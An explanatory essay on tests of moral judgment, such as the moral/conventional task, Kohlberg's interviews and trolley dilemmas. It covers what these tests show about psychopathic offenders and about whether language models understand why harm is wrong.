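# Testing whether an agent understands that harm is wrong: moral judgment tasks, psychopathy and language models

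## What would show that an agent understands why harm is wrong?

Psychologists use tests of moral judgment, which include interviews, questionnaires and short stories, to study how people tell right from wrong. The person being tested says whether an act is wrong, and sometimes how wrong it is and why. Psychologists have given these tests to the general public and to prisoners with psychopathy, a personality condition that combines callousness, lack of guilt and empathy, manipulation and antisocial conduct. Researchers now put the same kinds of question to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A correct answer from a prisoner with psychopathy or a language model is hard to interpret, because either can reach it in more than one way.

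Suppose a teacher shows four children a picture of a boy raising his fist at a smaller boy, and all four say, "It is wrong to hit him." Ruth says this because she sees that the blow would hurt the smaller boy and make him afraid to come to school tomorrow. Sam has memorized that hitting is wrong, as he memorized the capital of France, and has nothing to add. Nina has no opinion of her own, but she is good at guessing what other people would say, and she says that. Karl gives the answer because he wants to please the teacher.

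Each child's answer is a verdict, and moral judgment is the act of reaching it. The children all give the same verdict. Ruth also has moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, which lets her judge new cases as well as repeat known answers. Nina and Karl show verbal compliance, which means they give the answer that people expect or reward, whether or not they grasp or accept the reasons for it. These states can occur together. Karl needs something like Nina's guess to please the teacher, and Ruth may want to please the teacher too, so signs of compliance do not prove that understanding is missing.

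We also can't predict from this how the children will behave at playtime. Ruth may know exactly what hitting does to someone and still hit a boy who has taken her ball, while Sam, who knows only the rule, may never hit anyone. How they act also depends on their motivation. Some philosophers, called motivational internalists, hold that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation with it.

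The teacher can learn more by changing the picture. If both boys now wear gloves and headguards and are having a boxing lesson, Ruth can drop her verdict, while Sam's rule still gives the same answer. Nina will probably get this one right too, because she knows what people say about boxing. To show that she is relying on common opinion, the teacher needs a case where there is none, such as imaginary twins, one of whom feels every blow that lands on the other. Even then, Nina might work out what people would say from what they generally care about. But her guesses would then have to reflect pain, fear and consent about as closely as Ruth's judgment does, and it becomes hard to say what she still lacks.

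### Two accounts of moral understanding

Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats understanding as a set of abilities. Let the moral claim be that it is wrong to hit the boy, and the reason be that it would hurt and frighten him. To understand why it is wrong, a person must accept both the claim and the reason, both must be correct, and in the right circumstances the person must be able to:

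- follow somebody else's explanation of why hitting him is wrong;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that it is wrong from the information that it would hurt and frighten him;
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for example from the information that a taunt would humiliate him;
- give the right reason when told that hitting him is wrong;
- give the right reason in the similar case, when told that the taunt is wrong.

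Doing these things successfully includes not condemning an act when the reason against it is absent. A child who still condemns the punches in the boxing lesson has not noticed that the reason has gone. Hills thinks that someone can know why an act is wrong and still lack some of these abilities. If the teacher tells Sam that hitting is wrong because it hurts, he then knows why, but he may still be unable to tell whether the taunt is wrong. Understanding is like knowing how to swim in that people get it by practice and seldom by being told. It also matters to how good an action is. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but on Hills's view his action lacks moral worth because he did not act for the reasons that make it right.

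Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), argues that this account is too narrow. For her, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and understanding why a particular act is wrong means knowing enough about why it is wrong. She and Hills disagree about an example in which Mary, who has studied the matter, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern animal farming is cruel, and Eleanor believes her. Hills thinks Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but does not understand why, because she cannot say what follows for fish or for animals that live in better conditions. Sliwa agrees that Eleanor is worse placed than Mary, but thinks this is because she knows so little. Mary can distinguish crowded stalls from the early separation of mothers and young, or from terror at slaughter, while Eleanor knows little more than that the farming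 is cruel. On Sliwa's view, Eleanor could close the gap by learning more, though this might take weeks of conversation.

Critics of this view point out that a student can accept every line of a proof on a teacher's word and still not see why the theorem follows. Sliwa replies that such a student has often not learned what the teacher knows, since a person can believe that a sentence is true without knowing exactly what it means. That seems right, but an examiner testing whether someone has understood the content of "hitting is wrong because it hurts", and not merely accepted the sentence, will end up checking more or less the abilities on Hills's list.

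The accounts differ over a woman whom Sliwa calls Julie. Julie is honest and kind, and reliably does the right thing because she responds to the features of a situation that matter. When asked to explain herself, she shrugs and says that it was just the right thing to do. She lacks abilities that Hills requires for understanding. Sliwa credits her with deep understanding, and treats skill at explanation as excellent evidence of understanding but not part of it. Sliwa also gives weight to first-hand experience. For example, when George Orwell watched a condemned man step around a puddle on the way to the gallows, he saw what was wrong with the execution without having to reason it out.

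On Hills's account, a test should ask for reasons, and Julie's shrug should lower her score. Sliwa's account suggests scoring Julie on many verdicts across many situations, preferably lifelike ones. Written stories may underrate her because she is good at picking out the features that matter, and a story's author has already done that. On both accounts, a single verdict is weak evidence, and we should expect an agent that understands why harm is wrong to change its verdicts when the reasons change.

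Julie's opposite is a person who explains well why acts are wrong but recognises few wrong acts. If explanations are only evidence of understanding, their value depends on how regularly the ability to explain and the ability to recognise occur together in the test-taker. An examiner can perhaps assume that they do in ordinary adults, but has to establish it for a manipulative prisoner or a computer program that has learned from other people's explanations.

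### The main tests

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) describes the three kinds of test researchers most often use to study moral judgment in psychopathy.

A sacrificial dilemma is a story in which harming one person would save several. In the switch version, a runaway train is heading for five people, and the test-taker decides whether to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the train is to push a heavyset man off a bridge into its path. Most people find the switch more acceptable than the push, although both trade one life for five. Researchers call the choice to sacrifice one person utilitarian, because it is based on consequences, and the refusal deontological, because it fits a duty such as not killing. Marshall and colleagues note that these dilemmas record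 the final choice and place little emphasis on the reasoning behind it. This is a serious limit here, because one person may push the man out of concern for the five, and another because he is not much bothered by pushing people off bridges.

Lawrence Kohlberg tested the reasons people give for their moral judgments. He interviewed them about dilemmas and scored their answers. In the best-known dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops through three levels, each with two stages. At the preconventional level, people think about punishment and their own interests. At the conventional level, they look to authority and other people's intentions, and at the postconventional level they appeal to general principles such as human rights. In the Defining Issues Test, a later questionnaire, people instead rank ready-made considerations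 by importance, and their P score reflects how much priority they give to the postconventional ones. Someone can earn a high P score whether they favour stealing the drug because life matters more than law or oppose it because theft would undermine rules on which everyone depends. Julie would do badly in the interview, which requires people to produce reasons, but the questionnaire would suit Nina because it only requires people to recognise good ones.

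The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much importance a person says he gives to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In a typical item, he rates how relevant it is, when deciding whether something is wrong, that somebody suffered. There is no correct set of answers. Marshall and colleagues repeat a comparison with taste buds that is common among researchers in this tradition, that preferring sweet food to salty food does not make anyone a better taster. A person who gives harm a low rating is therefore saying that it matters little to him, but he may fully understand why it matters to others.

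Psychologists built one further instrument, the moral/conventional task, with something closer to the difference between Ruth and Sam in mind.

### When a test measures what its name promises

Whether any of these instruments measures moral understanding is a question about validity, and psychologists worked out the vocabulary for it in the 1950s. A committee of the American Psychological Association was specifying what test-makers should investigate before publishing a test, and found that it had to distinguish four types of validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the classic statement of the newest type, construct validity.

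Predictive validity is the simplest to check. The investigator gives the test, later obtains an independent measure of what she wants to predict, and computes the correlation between the two. Cronbach and Meehl group this with other procedures that rely on an outside criterion. For the four children, the criterion might be the number of fights each starts in the following year. The correlation would be useful, but it would not show whether the test measures understanding. Sam may start the fewest fights. One test could identify Ruth's understanding accurately but predict fights badly, while another could predict fights well because it measures fear of punishment.

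Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is meant to measure. Nobody can observe moral understanding directly and compare test scores with it, so investigators have to build a case from many results, checking whether each is what they would expect if the test measured moral understanding.

Part of the case is discriminant validity, which requires that scores not correlate too strongly with scores on tests of something else. A test of moral understanding would fail this requirement if it mostly ranked people by vocabulary, or by impression management, the habit of answering to look good to whoever will read the answers. Measurement error can hide such an overlap, so psychologists correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities (a reliability of 1 means a test has no random error). If a moral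 test and a vocabulary test correlate at 0.50 and each has a reliability of 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.50 / √(0.70 × 0.70), or about 0.71. About half of the variation in whatever the moral test reliably measures would then be shared with vocabulary.

AI researchers have adopted the same vocabulary for benchmarks, the standard sets of questions they use to score models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

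### Two hard cases: psychopathic offenders and language models

The idea that psychopathy involves a moral defect is older than any of these tests. Marshall and colleagues trace it to the British physician James Prichard, who wrote of "moral insanity" in the 1830s, and to Hervey Cleckley's *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). The traits they list include superficial charm, narcissism, dishonesty, guiltlessness and poor impulse control. The question also matters in law, because some scholars argue that psychopathic offenders lack the moral knowledge that responsibility requires.

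Researchers usually measure psychopathy in prisoners with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the prisoner, reads the records, and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. Many researchers count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy. Some items concern feelings, such as lack of remorse, and others concern conduct, such as a varied criminal record, so two prisoners with the same total can differ a good deal in callousness. For students and the general public, researchers mostly use self-report scales, on which people rate how well statements describe them. These scales are cheap and pick up milder traits in people who have never been to prison, but they depend on honest answers, and dishonesty is part of psychopathy. The same concern applies to the moral tests, because a prisoner who suspects that a parole board will see his answers has a stronger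 version of Karl's motive.

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. In the first stage of training, developers have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, and adjust the values to improve the predictions. In a later stage, the model produces answers, people (or other models standing in for them) judge which are better, and further training makes answers of the approved kind more likely. The first stage rewards what Nina does and the later one rewards what Karl does, although the model doesn't have to want to please anyone. This comparison covers only what the training rewards, not what the network has to learn to earn the reward. As the case of the twins suggested, predicting moral opinion well enough might require learning quite a lot.

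Researchers who study this gap have borrowed the terms "competence" and "performance" from the linguist Noam Chomsky. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), competence originally meant a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance meant the use of that knowledge on particular occasions. A tired speaker stumbles over sentences she knows how to form, so her performance falls short of her competence. With language models, the worry is that performance exceeds competence. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, worked with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere on a plan for testing models, which was published in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, May says it is possible to perform well without understanding. He defines moral performance as producing morally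 appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

Other definitions of moral competence are weaker or stronger than May's. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which Sam could do by following his memorised rule. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions a much stronger sense that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and no current language model meets it. May's definition is the most useful of the three for testing because it demands more than Sam's rule but leaves concern for others as a separate question. An examiner can therefore test competence by changing the considerations in a case and seeing whether the output changes with them.

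Most examiners have not done this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say that existing evaluations focus primarily on whether models can match human judgments. Nina would do well on those, and so might a model that merely imitates the moral reasoning in its training text. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) and other recent papers call this the facsimile problem. The test used by Kilov and colleagues is more demanding than their definition. It scores five things: whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, how it weights them, what reasons it attaches to them, whether it combines them into a coherent judgment, and whether it recognises that information is missing. Hills's six abilities don't include the last of these, but probably should. A child who looks at the picture of the raised fist and first asks whether the two boys are playing has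 understood something about why hitting is wrong.

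## Can the moral/conventional task separate a grasp of harm from knowledge of rules?

A child who has memorised a list of school rules, as Sam has, will say that hitting and talking in class are both wrong because the list forbids both. Elliot Turiel, a psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that children can tell moral rules from conventional ones much earlier than his teacher, Kohlberg, believed. Kohlberg thought that children between about two and a half and six call an act wrong because they expect someone to punish it, and that they learn to tell morality from convention only later. In the 1970s Turiel began to test his idea with colleagues who included Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana, using a method that most researchers now call the moral/conventional task.

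### How the task works

The interviewer tells a short story about something familiar, such as one boy hitting another because he wants the swing. She then asks:

- Was it OK for him to do that?
- How bad was it?
- What if the teacher said there was no rule against hitting in this school? Would it be OK then?
- Would it be OK in another school, or in another country, or when your grandparents were children?
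- Why is it wrong?

Next the interviewer tells a story about a girl who talks in class without raising her hand, and asks the same questions. Ruth will say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, and in any country, because it hurts. She will say that talking is wrong here, but fine if the teacher doesn't mind or in schools with different rules. If the interviewer asks why talking is wrong here, Ruth will mention the rule, or the trouble with everyone talking at once.

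Stich (2024) explains in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem* that Turiel's group classifies a judgment as moral or conventional by the answers about the teacher and about other places and times. They leave out seriousness because people don't always judge moral violations to be more serious than conventional ones. In studies the group reported in 1987, people judged wearing pyjamas to school, which only breaks a convention, to be more serious than stealing a pencil.

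The question about the teacher tests for authority independence, which an act has if it would still be wrong when the person in charge allowed it. When a child imagines that the teacher allows hitting, she removes the rule but not the injury. If the rule was her only reason, she should say that hitting is now OK. If her reason was the pain, she should say it is still wrong, because a blow hurts just as much with the teacher's permission. A list of rules doesn't contain the answer, so she has to work it out from whatever she thinks made the act wrong.

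Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that independence from authority is not peculiar to morality. Most descriptions are true or false because of facts that nobody can change just by saying so. A teacher can't dry a wet floor, for example, by announcing that it is dry. Hitting stays wrong whatever a teacher says because its wrongness depends partly on the distress it causes, so Levy expects people who are unmoved by distress to have trouble with the question. But he thinks they can still learn which acts other people put in which category, much as an anthropologist can learn how a society uses its moral words without sharing its morals. Sam could get the answer even more simply from a parent who says "never hit anyone, whatever your teacher tells you", because that rule adds the answer to Sam's list.

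### What children say

Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich review the research on children in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Most children answer differently about moral and conventional violations by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. Researchers have found the same pattern in children of several nationalities and religions, and in autistic children. Children who saw every rule as something adults enforce would not answer this way, so Kohlberg was wrong about this age group.

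He may have been right about even younger children. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* reports on 93 children who watched puppets harm someone, destroy property or sort objects incorrectly. At two and a half, the children's judgments of the moral and conventional acts correlated at 0.78, but a year later the correlation was only 0.30. Children may therefore begin by treating the two kinds of act much alike and separate them later, though still years earlier than Kohlberg thought. The correlations don't settle this, because the first could also be high if every child condemned harm more strongly than incorrect sorting but some were stricter than others about both.

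Turiel also has an account of how children come to see the difference. A child who watches someone get pushed off a swing connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself. She compares what happened with what would have happened without the push, decides that no push would have been better, and concludes, without needing an adult to tell her, that people shouldn't push each other. If this is right, a child who passes the task has something close to moral understanding, because she reached her verdict by reasoning from the harm. Machery and Stich object that the last step doesn't follow. A child can think it would be better if nobody were hurt without concluding that people ought not to hurt each other, and Turiel doesn't explain how she gets from the first thought to the second. The interviews also don't show how a child arrived at her answers.

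### Working out a score

Suppose an examiner uses eight acts. Hitting, pulling hair, pushing someone off a swing and breaking a classmate's toy are the moral ones. Talking in class, chewing gum, wearing pyjamas to school and calling the teacher by her first name are the conventional ones. For each act, she records whether the child says it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. The difference score is the proportion of moral acts that the child still calls wrong, minus the proportion of conventional acts. Our four children might do as follows:

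| | Moral acts still wrong if allowed | Conventional acts still wrong if allowed | Difference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 |
| Karl | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Nina | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 |

Karl wants to please his teacher and thinks the way to do it is to be strict about everything, so he says that all eight acts would still be wrong without the rules. He scores 4/4 − 4/4 = 0, although he would have earned full marks on the moral acts alone. Sam knows only the rules, so once the examiner removes them he says that none of the acts would be wrong, and he also scores 0. The examiner should therefore report both proportions along with the difference, because a child who objects to everything and a child who objects to nothing get the same score. The psychopathic prisoners whom the psychologist James Blair tested in the 1990s erred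 as Karl did, by judging the conventional acts too strictly. The test is also coarse, because with only four acts of each kind, one changed answer moves the score by 0.25.

Nina scores 1, the same as Ruth. She knows that people let teachers decide about chewing gum but not about hitting. The task can therefore distinguish Ruth from a child who has only a list of rules, but not from a child who is good at guessing what other people would say.

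### Harm with permission

Another problem is that ordinary adults often fail to give the expected answers about harm. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, noticed that the harmful acts in earlier studies were nearly all things that children do to each other, even when the participants were murderers in prison. Their online survey, completed by 1,635 adult volunteers, covered a wider range of acts.

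Each volunteer read two versions of one scenario. In one scenario, Sergeant Anderson trains elite American commandos by staging interrogations in which he threatens and physically abuses them. Trainees often end up with bruises or injuries that last a week or more. In one version the Pentagon and his superiors have forbidden the abuse. In the other there has never been a ban, and his superiors have told him that it is acceptable. Half of the scenario pairs came in the reverse order. After each version the volunteer said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. These are the percentages who said that it was OK:

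| Harmful act | When allowed | When prohibited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusing commando trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Because everyone answered both versions, at least 49 per cent of those who read about the sergeant must have accepted the abuse when it was permitted and rejected it when it wasn't. Other volunteers judged acts set in different times and places. Many thought it was OK for a ship's officer to give a drunken sailor five lashes 300 years ago, but not in 2004. Eleven per cent thought slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7 per cent thought it was OK in the American South. Kelly and colleagues conclude that people judging harmful acts don't reliably give the answers that Turiel's group counts as moral.

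This is less damaging than it looks. In the version with the ban, the sergeant hurts his trainees and also disobeys orders. The scenario says that most people in the military find the training helpful, so a volunteer could think the harm justified and object only to the disobedience. She would then have no objection once the ban was removed, but that wouldn't mean she thinks the Pentagon can make cruelty acceptable, since she never considered the training cruel. Pulling hair is harder to justify, and 86 per cent rejected it even with permission. But about half accepted hitting with permission, and hitting is the act that the playground studies rely on. The survey also has weaknesses. The volunteers chose to take part, and the order of the two versions affected the answers in all but three of the scenarios, an effect the researchers could not explain.

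Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza criticised the argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. Piazza and Sousa later argued, in *When Injustice Is at Stake, Moral Judgments Are Not Parochial*, that people stick to their verdict across places and times when they think a harm is unjust. On their view, an example of harm that people think is fair doesn't count against Turiel. The evidence since then is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a later study by Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and others, in which people judged harmful acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away. The entry treats the whole question as open. Stich is a co-author of both studies and of the entry, and in his 2024 paper he advises readers to study the exchange and make up their own minds.

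Consent raises a related difficulty. Levy notes that boxers can waive their right not to be punched, so "authority" in this task has to mean the authority of someone other than the victim. A boxer can permit a punch to his own face, but his coach can't permit it for him. Ruth has a good reason to drop her verdict on the boys in the boxing lesson, because they have agreed to be punched. An examiner who marks her down for accepting a harmful act with permission would be penalising her for recognising that consent matters.

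### When the answers come apart

People's answers to the task's questions often don't go together as we would expect if it measured one capacity. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people about Bill, who spits into his water glass at a dinner party and then drinks from it. American college students said that this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, but they did not say that it would be wrong everywhere. Nichols thinks that a rule seems independent of authority when breaking it arouses a strong feeling, such as disgust at spitting or distress at someone's pain. If he is right, a person could pass the task because hitting upsets them, without having much idea why it is wrong.

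Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment but also asked whether anyone was negatively affected, which Nichols had not. Seventy-one per cent of participants thought that the other guests were, and those who did were more likely to say that the spitting would be wrong even if the host allowed it. Royzman et al. (2011) report that harm, understood broadly, predicted such judgments better than negative feeling did, both for the spitting and for incest between siblings. The survey by Kelly and colleagues also counts against Nichols. Eating a dead relative at a funeral presumably disgusted most of the volunteers wherever it happened, yet 74 per cent accepted it in a foreign culture and 56 per cent in Northern California.

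In a study by Turiel's group, many American students said that incest would be wrong whatever the law allowed, and in other countries too, so by the group's criteria they were making a moral judgment. But their reasons mostly appealed to what is normal, natural or customary, and seldom to harm. The group preferred to keep the word "moral" for clear cases, where someone suffers harm or unfairness and there is no important consideration on the other side. Abortion, for example, is not a clear case, because people disagree about whether there is a victim. Machery and Stich say that this seems to be just a choice about words. The choice is reasonable for studying four-year-olds, but it means that the task shows little about how people weigh a harm against something else, which is when adults most need to understand why harm is wrong.

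Low scores have other possible causes. In a 2002 conference paper by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, children no longer separated moral from conventional acts when the conventional ones seemed to them equally serious. So in some studies children may have been sorting bad acts from trivial ones, though the pyjamas and the pencil suggest that this doesn't explain every result. In 2014, Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin used a short reasoning test that shows whether people stop to check the first answer that comes to mind. People who did badly on it were more likely to say that a harmless act, such as wearing pyjamas to work, would be wrong even in a country where everyone had agreed to allow it. This is a problem of discriminant validity, because someone may score low on the moral/conventional task when they simply find it hard to think about imaginary situations. An examiner who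 compares two groups therefore has to check that they reason roughly equally well.

### Beliefs about harm in other cultures

The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues presented a large set of stories to orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, and to Americans in Chicago. In one, a man gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. In another, a widow eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either, but the Indian participants thought both were seriously wrong, and by Shweder's criteria they were making moral judgments. He concluded that people in many societies often make moral judgments about things that have nothing to do with harm.

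Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indian participants did see harm in these acts. The participants believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation, and that fish would stimulate the widow's desires and might lead her to have sex, which would make her dead husband's spirit suffer. The two groups disagreed about what the acts would cause but could still agree that causing suffering is wrong. This is the best reply from Turiel's school. An examiner who doesn't ask who is hurt can mistake an unfamiliar belief about souls for a failure to understand harm.

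The psychologist Jonathan Haidt did ask people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether anyone was hurt in stories such as one about a family who eat their dog after a car has killed it. Poorer participants in particular condemned acts that they called harmless. But to decide whether a judgment was moral, Haidt asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the custom would be wrong in a foreign country. Turiel's group does not count answers about punishment as evidence of a moral judgment, since people also punish breaches of convention. Haidt also did not ask whether the act would still be wrong if an authority permitted it.

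More recent studies avoid this objection. Renatas Berniūnas worked with participants in Mongolia, and Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) later did similar work with Chinese participants. Both studies included questions about harm as well as questions close to Turiel's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they considered harmless. The acts in these studies included cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. The results show that a person can think a rule is independent of authority without thinking that harm is the reason, though two studies can't settle the matter for every culture.

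### What "moral judgment" refers to

Stich thinks much of this dispute comes from people talking past each other, because Turiel, Shweder and Haidt each used different questions to decide which judgments were moral. Later versions of the task add to the confusion. Huebner, Lee and Hauser (2010), in *The Moral-Conventional Distinction in Mature Moral Competence*, asked how bad an act was, how severely the person should be punished, whether the act would be wrong if the person lived where everyone did it, and whether it would be OK if the government passed a law allowing it. Turiel's group would not classify judgments by the first two questions. The third differs from theirs because it changes what everyone does as well as where the act happens. This can change how much harm the act causes, since driving on the left, for example, is dangerous in Kansas but safe where everyone does it.

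Other researchers simply ask people whether an issue is "moral". In one study that Stich describes, Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues told people to call an issue moral if they thought its rightness or wrongness was non-negotiable and objectively grounded. By this standard, 72 per cent said that the death penalty was not a moral issue, and 10 per cent said the same of rape. Others rely on their own sense of what is moral. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for example, researchers treat agreement that a government should help its own people even at some cost to foreigners as a moral judgment. Stich doubts that these methods pick out the same judgments, and concludes that there is no such thing as moral judgment. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, also doubts that moral judgment is a distinctive kind of judgment.

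Stich admits that nobody has carefully compared any two of the methods to see where their results differ, so his conclusion goes further than his evidence. But he is right that researchers can't assume a result from one method holds for another just because both are said to measure "moral judgment". We can test whether someone grasps why harm is wrong without settling what counts as moral judgment, by asking whether their verdict depends on whether the act is permitted or on the pain it causes.

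The standard task changes only whether an act is permitted. That was enough to show that four-year-olds have more than a flat list of rules, and Turiel's critics have not overturned this finding. But passing doesn't prove that a person understands harm, and failing doesn't prove that they don't. An examiner could learn more by also changing whether the act causes pain. Suppose a new girl in the class has an illness that makes every voice hurt her ears. Ruth should now say that talking is wrong even if the teacher allows it, while Sam, however long his list, will still say it's up to the teacher.

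## Do psychopathic offenders fail tests of moral judgment?

James Blair gave the moral/conventional task to psychopathic patients because he had a theory about why they might fail it. In several social species, an attacker holds back when its opponent signals submission. Blair (1995), in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality*, suggested that people have a similar mechanism, which restrains their aggression when they see someone in distress. He thought children need it to learn the difference between hitting and talking in class, and that psychopaths might lack it. A psychopath would then see hitting as just another broken rule and would say, like Sam, that it was fine if the teacher allowed it.

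Blair tested ten psychopathic patients, all white men detained at a treatment facility, using stories about children, such as a child who hits another child and a boy who wears a skirt. Unlike the non-psychopathic controls, the patients tended to say that the conventional acts, like the moral ones, would be wrong even if someone in charge allowed them. This was the opposite of the mistake Blair expected.

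Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, points out that only six of the ten men failed to draw the distinction that the controls drew. With so few men, the failure rate among men like them could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), even if Blair's patients were typical. But they may not have been typical. Blair identified them as psychopaths from their files and left out four of the 20 items on the PCL-R. Their adjusted average was 31.6, so some of them may have scored below 30, the usual threshold.

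Blair attributed the strange result to impression management: the men hoped for early release, so they tried to look reformed by taking every rule seriously, much as Karl did. Levy mentions a rival reading, that the men were sincere and regard all rules as moral. Neither reading is fully convincing. If the men wanted to look reformed, they did it badly. Nina would have objected to the hitting and let the teacher decide about the skirt, because she knows decent people say this. So either the men misjudged what the staff wanted to hear, or they didn't know which rules other people treat as absolute. On the rival reading, they respected even dress codes, which is hard to reconcile with their records, though people do break rules they sincerely accept.

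### Forcing a choice

To test whether psychopathic offenders can tell acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that merely break a rule, an examiner needs a task in which strict answers bring no advantage. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed one for *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. Each person was given a list of acts, told that exactly half would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked to identify that half.

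Suppose the list contains the eight acts from the scoring example, four moral and four conventional. In Blair's version, Karl can say that all eight would still be wrong without a rule, but the forced choice lets him name only four. If he includes chewing gum, he has to leave out a moral act such as hitting. He would then be implying that hitting is fine without a rule, which would probably make a bad impression on a parole board.

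An offender who guesses has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting the whole list correctly, because there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to pick four of the eight acts as the moral ones and only one is right. In another 16 of the 70 ways, he picks three moral acts and one conventional one, which puts six of the eight acts in the right place. He therefore has a 17 in 70 chance, or about 24 per cent, of getting at least six right.

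The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some of the narrower groups of traits, or facets, that make up the PCL-R did. Levy reports that intelligence accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, and that prisoners did worse if they scored high on the affective facet, which covers traits such as callousness and shallow emotion.

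Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. They were right not to go further and claim that psychopathic people do know. A study of 109 prisoners would almost certainly detect a true correlation of 0.40 between psychopathy and poor sorting, but if the true correlation were 0.16, it would find a statistically significant result less than four times in ten.

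A forced choice also can't show whether Blair's explanation or the rival one is right, because the prisoner only has to rank the acts. A man who sincerely believes that all eight would be wrong even without a rule against them can still get full marks by picking the four that seem worst to him.

### Knowing what other people think

Levy's more basic complaint is that Aharoni's group changed the question. Blair asked the patients whether an act would be wrong without the rule, while Aharoni's group, as Levy describes the study, asked the prisoners whether normal people would think it wrong without the rule. Nina and Levy's anthropologist could both answer the second question just from knowing how other people use moral words.

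Philosophers use the word "amoralist" for someone who knows the moral rules but doesn't subscribe to them, and who uses "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong. Levy thinks psychopaths may be like this. On his account, they can tell which acts people call wrong, but they don't believe that the acts are wrong because of the distress they cause. Since knowing something requires believing it, Levy concludes that psychopaths lack an important part of moral knowledge. Cleckley compared one of his patients to a colour-blind man who repeats the words and glibly says that he understands. Internalists argue differently, inferring that psychopaths don't make sincere moral judgments from the fact that they aren't motivated to act on them.

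Levy also objects, correctly, that it helped the prisoners to know that half the acts belonged in each group. Suppose a prisoner recognises three of the moral acts and three of the conventional ones but has no idea about the other two. If he knows the split, he knows that one of the two goes in each group, so he has an even chance of sorting the whole list correctly. Otherwise his chance is one in four. But the controls had the same help. It could have hidden a deficit if it had made the task so easy that almost everyone got everything right, but then IQ would have had little variation to explain.

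Intelligence helps with most sorting tasks, so the IQ result is only weak evidence that the prisoners were relying on patterns in how other people talk. The result for the affective facet is better evidence for Levy's view. He suggests that prisoners fell back on their own judgment when they couldn't work out an answer by other means, and that the more callous ones then did worse. This fits the data, though researchers who test several facets will sometimes find a link by chance.

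In a 2014 follow-up, *What's Wrong?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl took up the same distinction between a person's own view and his knowledge of society's view, and pointed out that the traditional task mixes the two. A patient who tells Blair that hitting would still be wrong may be endorsing the claim or reporting what everybody says. So Levy's complaint about the forced choice applies to Blair's version as well, even though Blair asks about the act itself.

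Levy predicts that psychopaths will deny that some moral requirements bind them, provided they are asked in the right way and have no reason to make a good impression. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that comes fairly close to testing this. The participants were American workers on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They all read the same kind of dilemmas, but some said whether they personally found the act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits gave unusual answers only because they misunderstood society's standards, psychopathy should have correlated equally strongly with both sets of answers. If they understood the standards perfectly but didn't share them, it should have correlated only with the personal answers.

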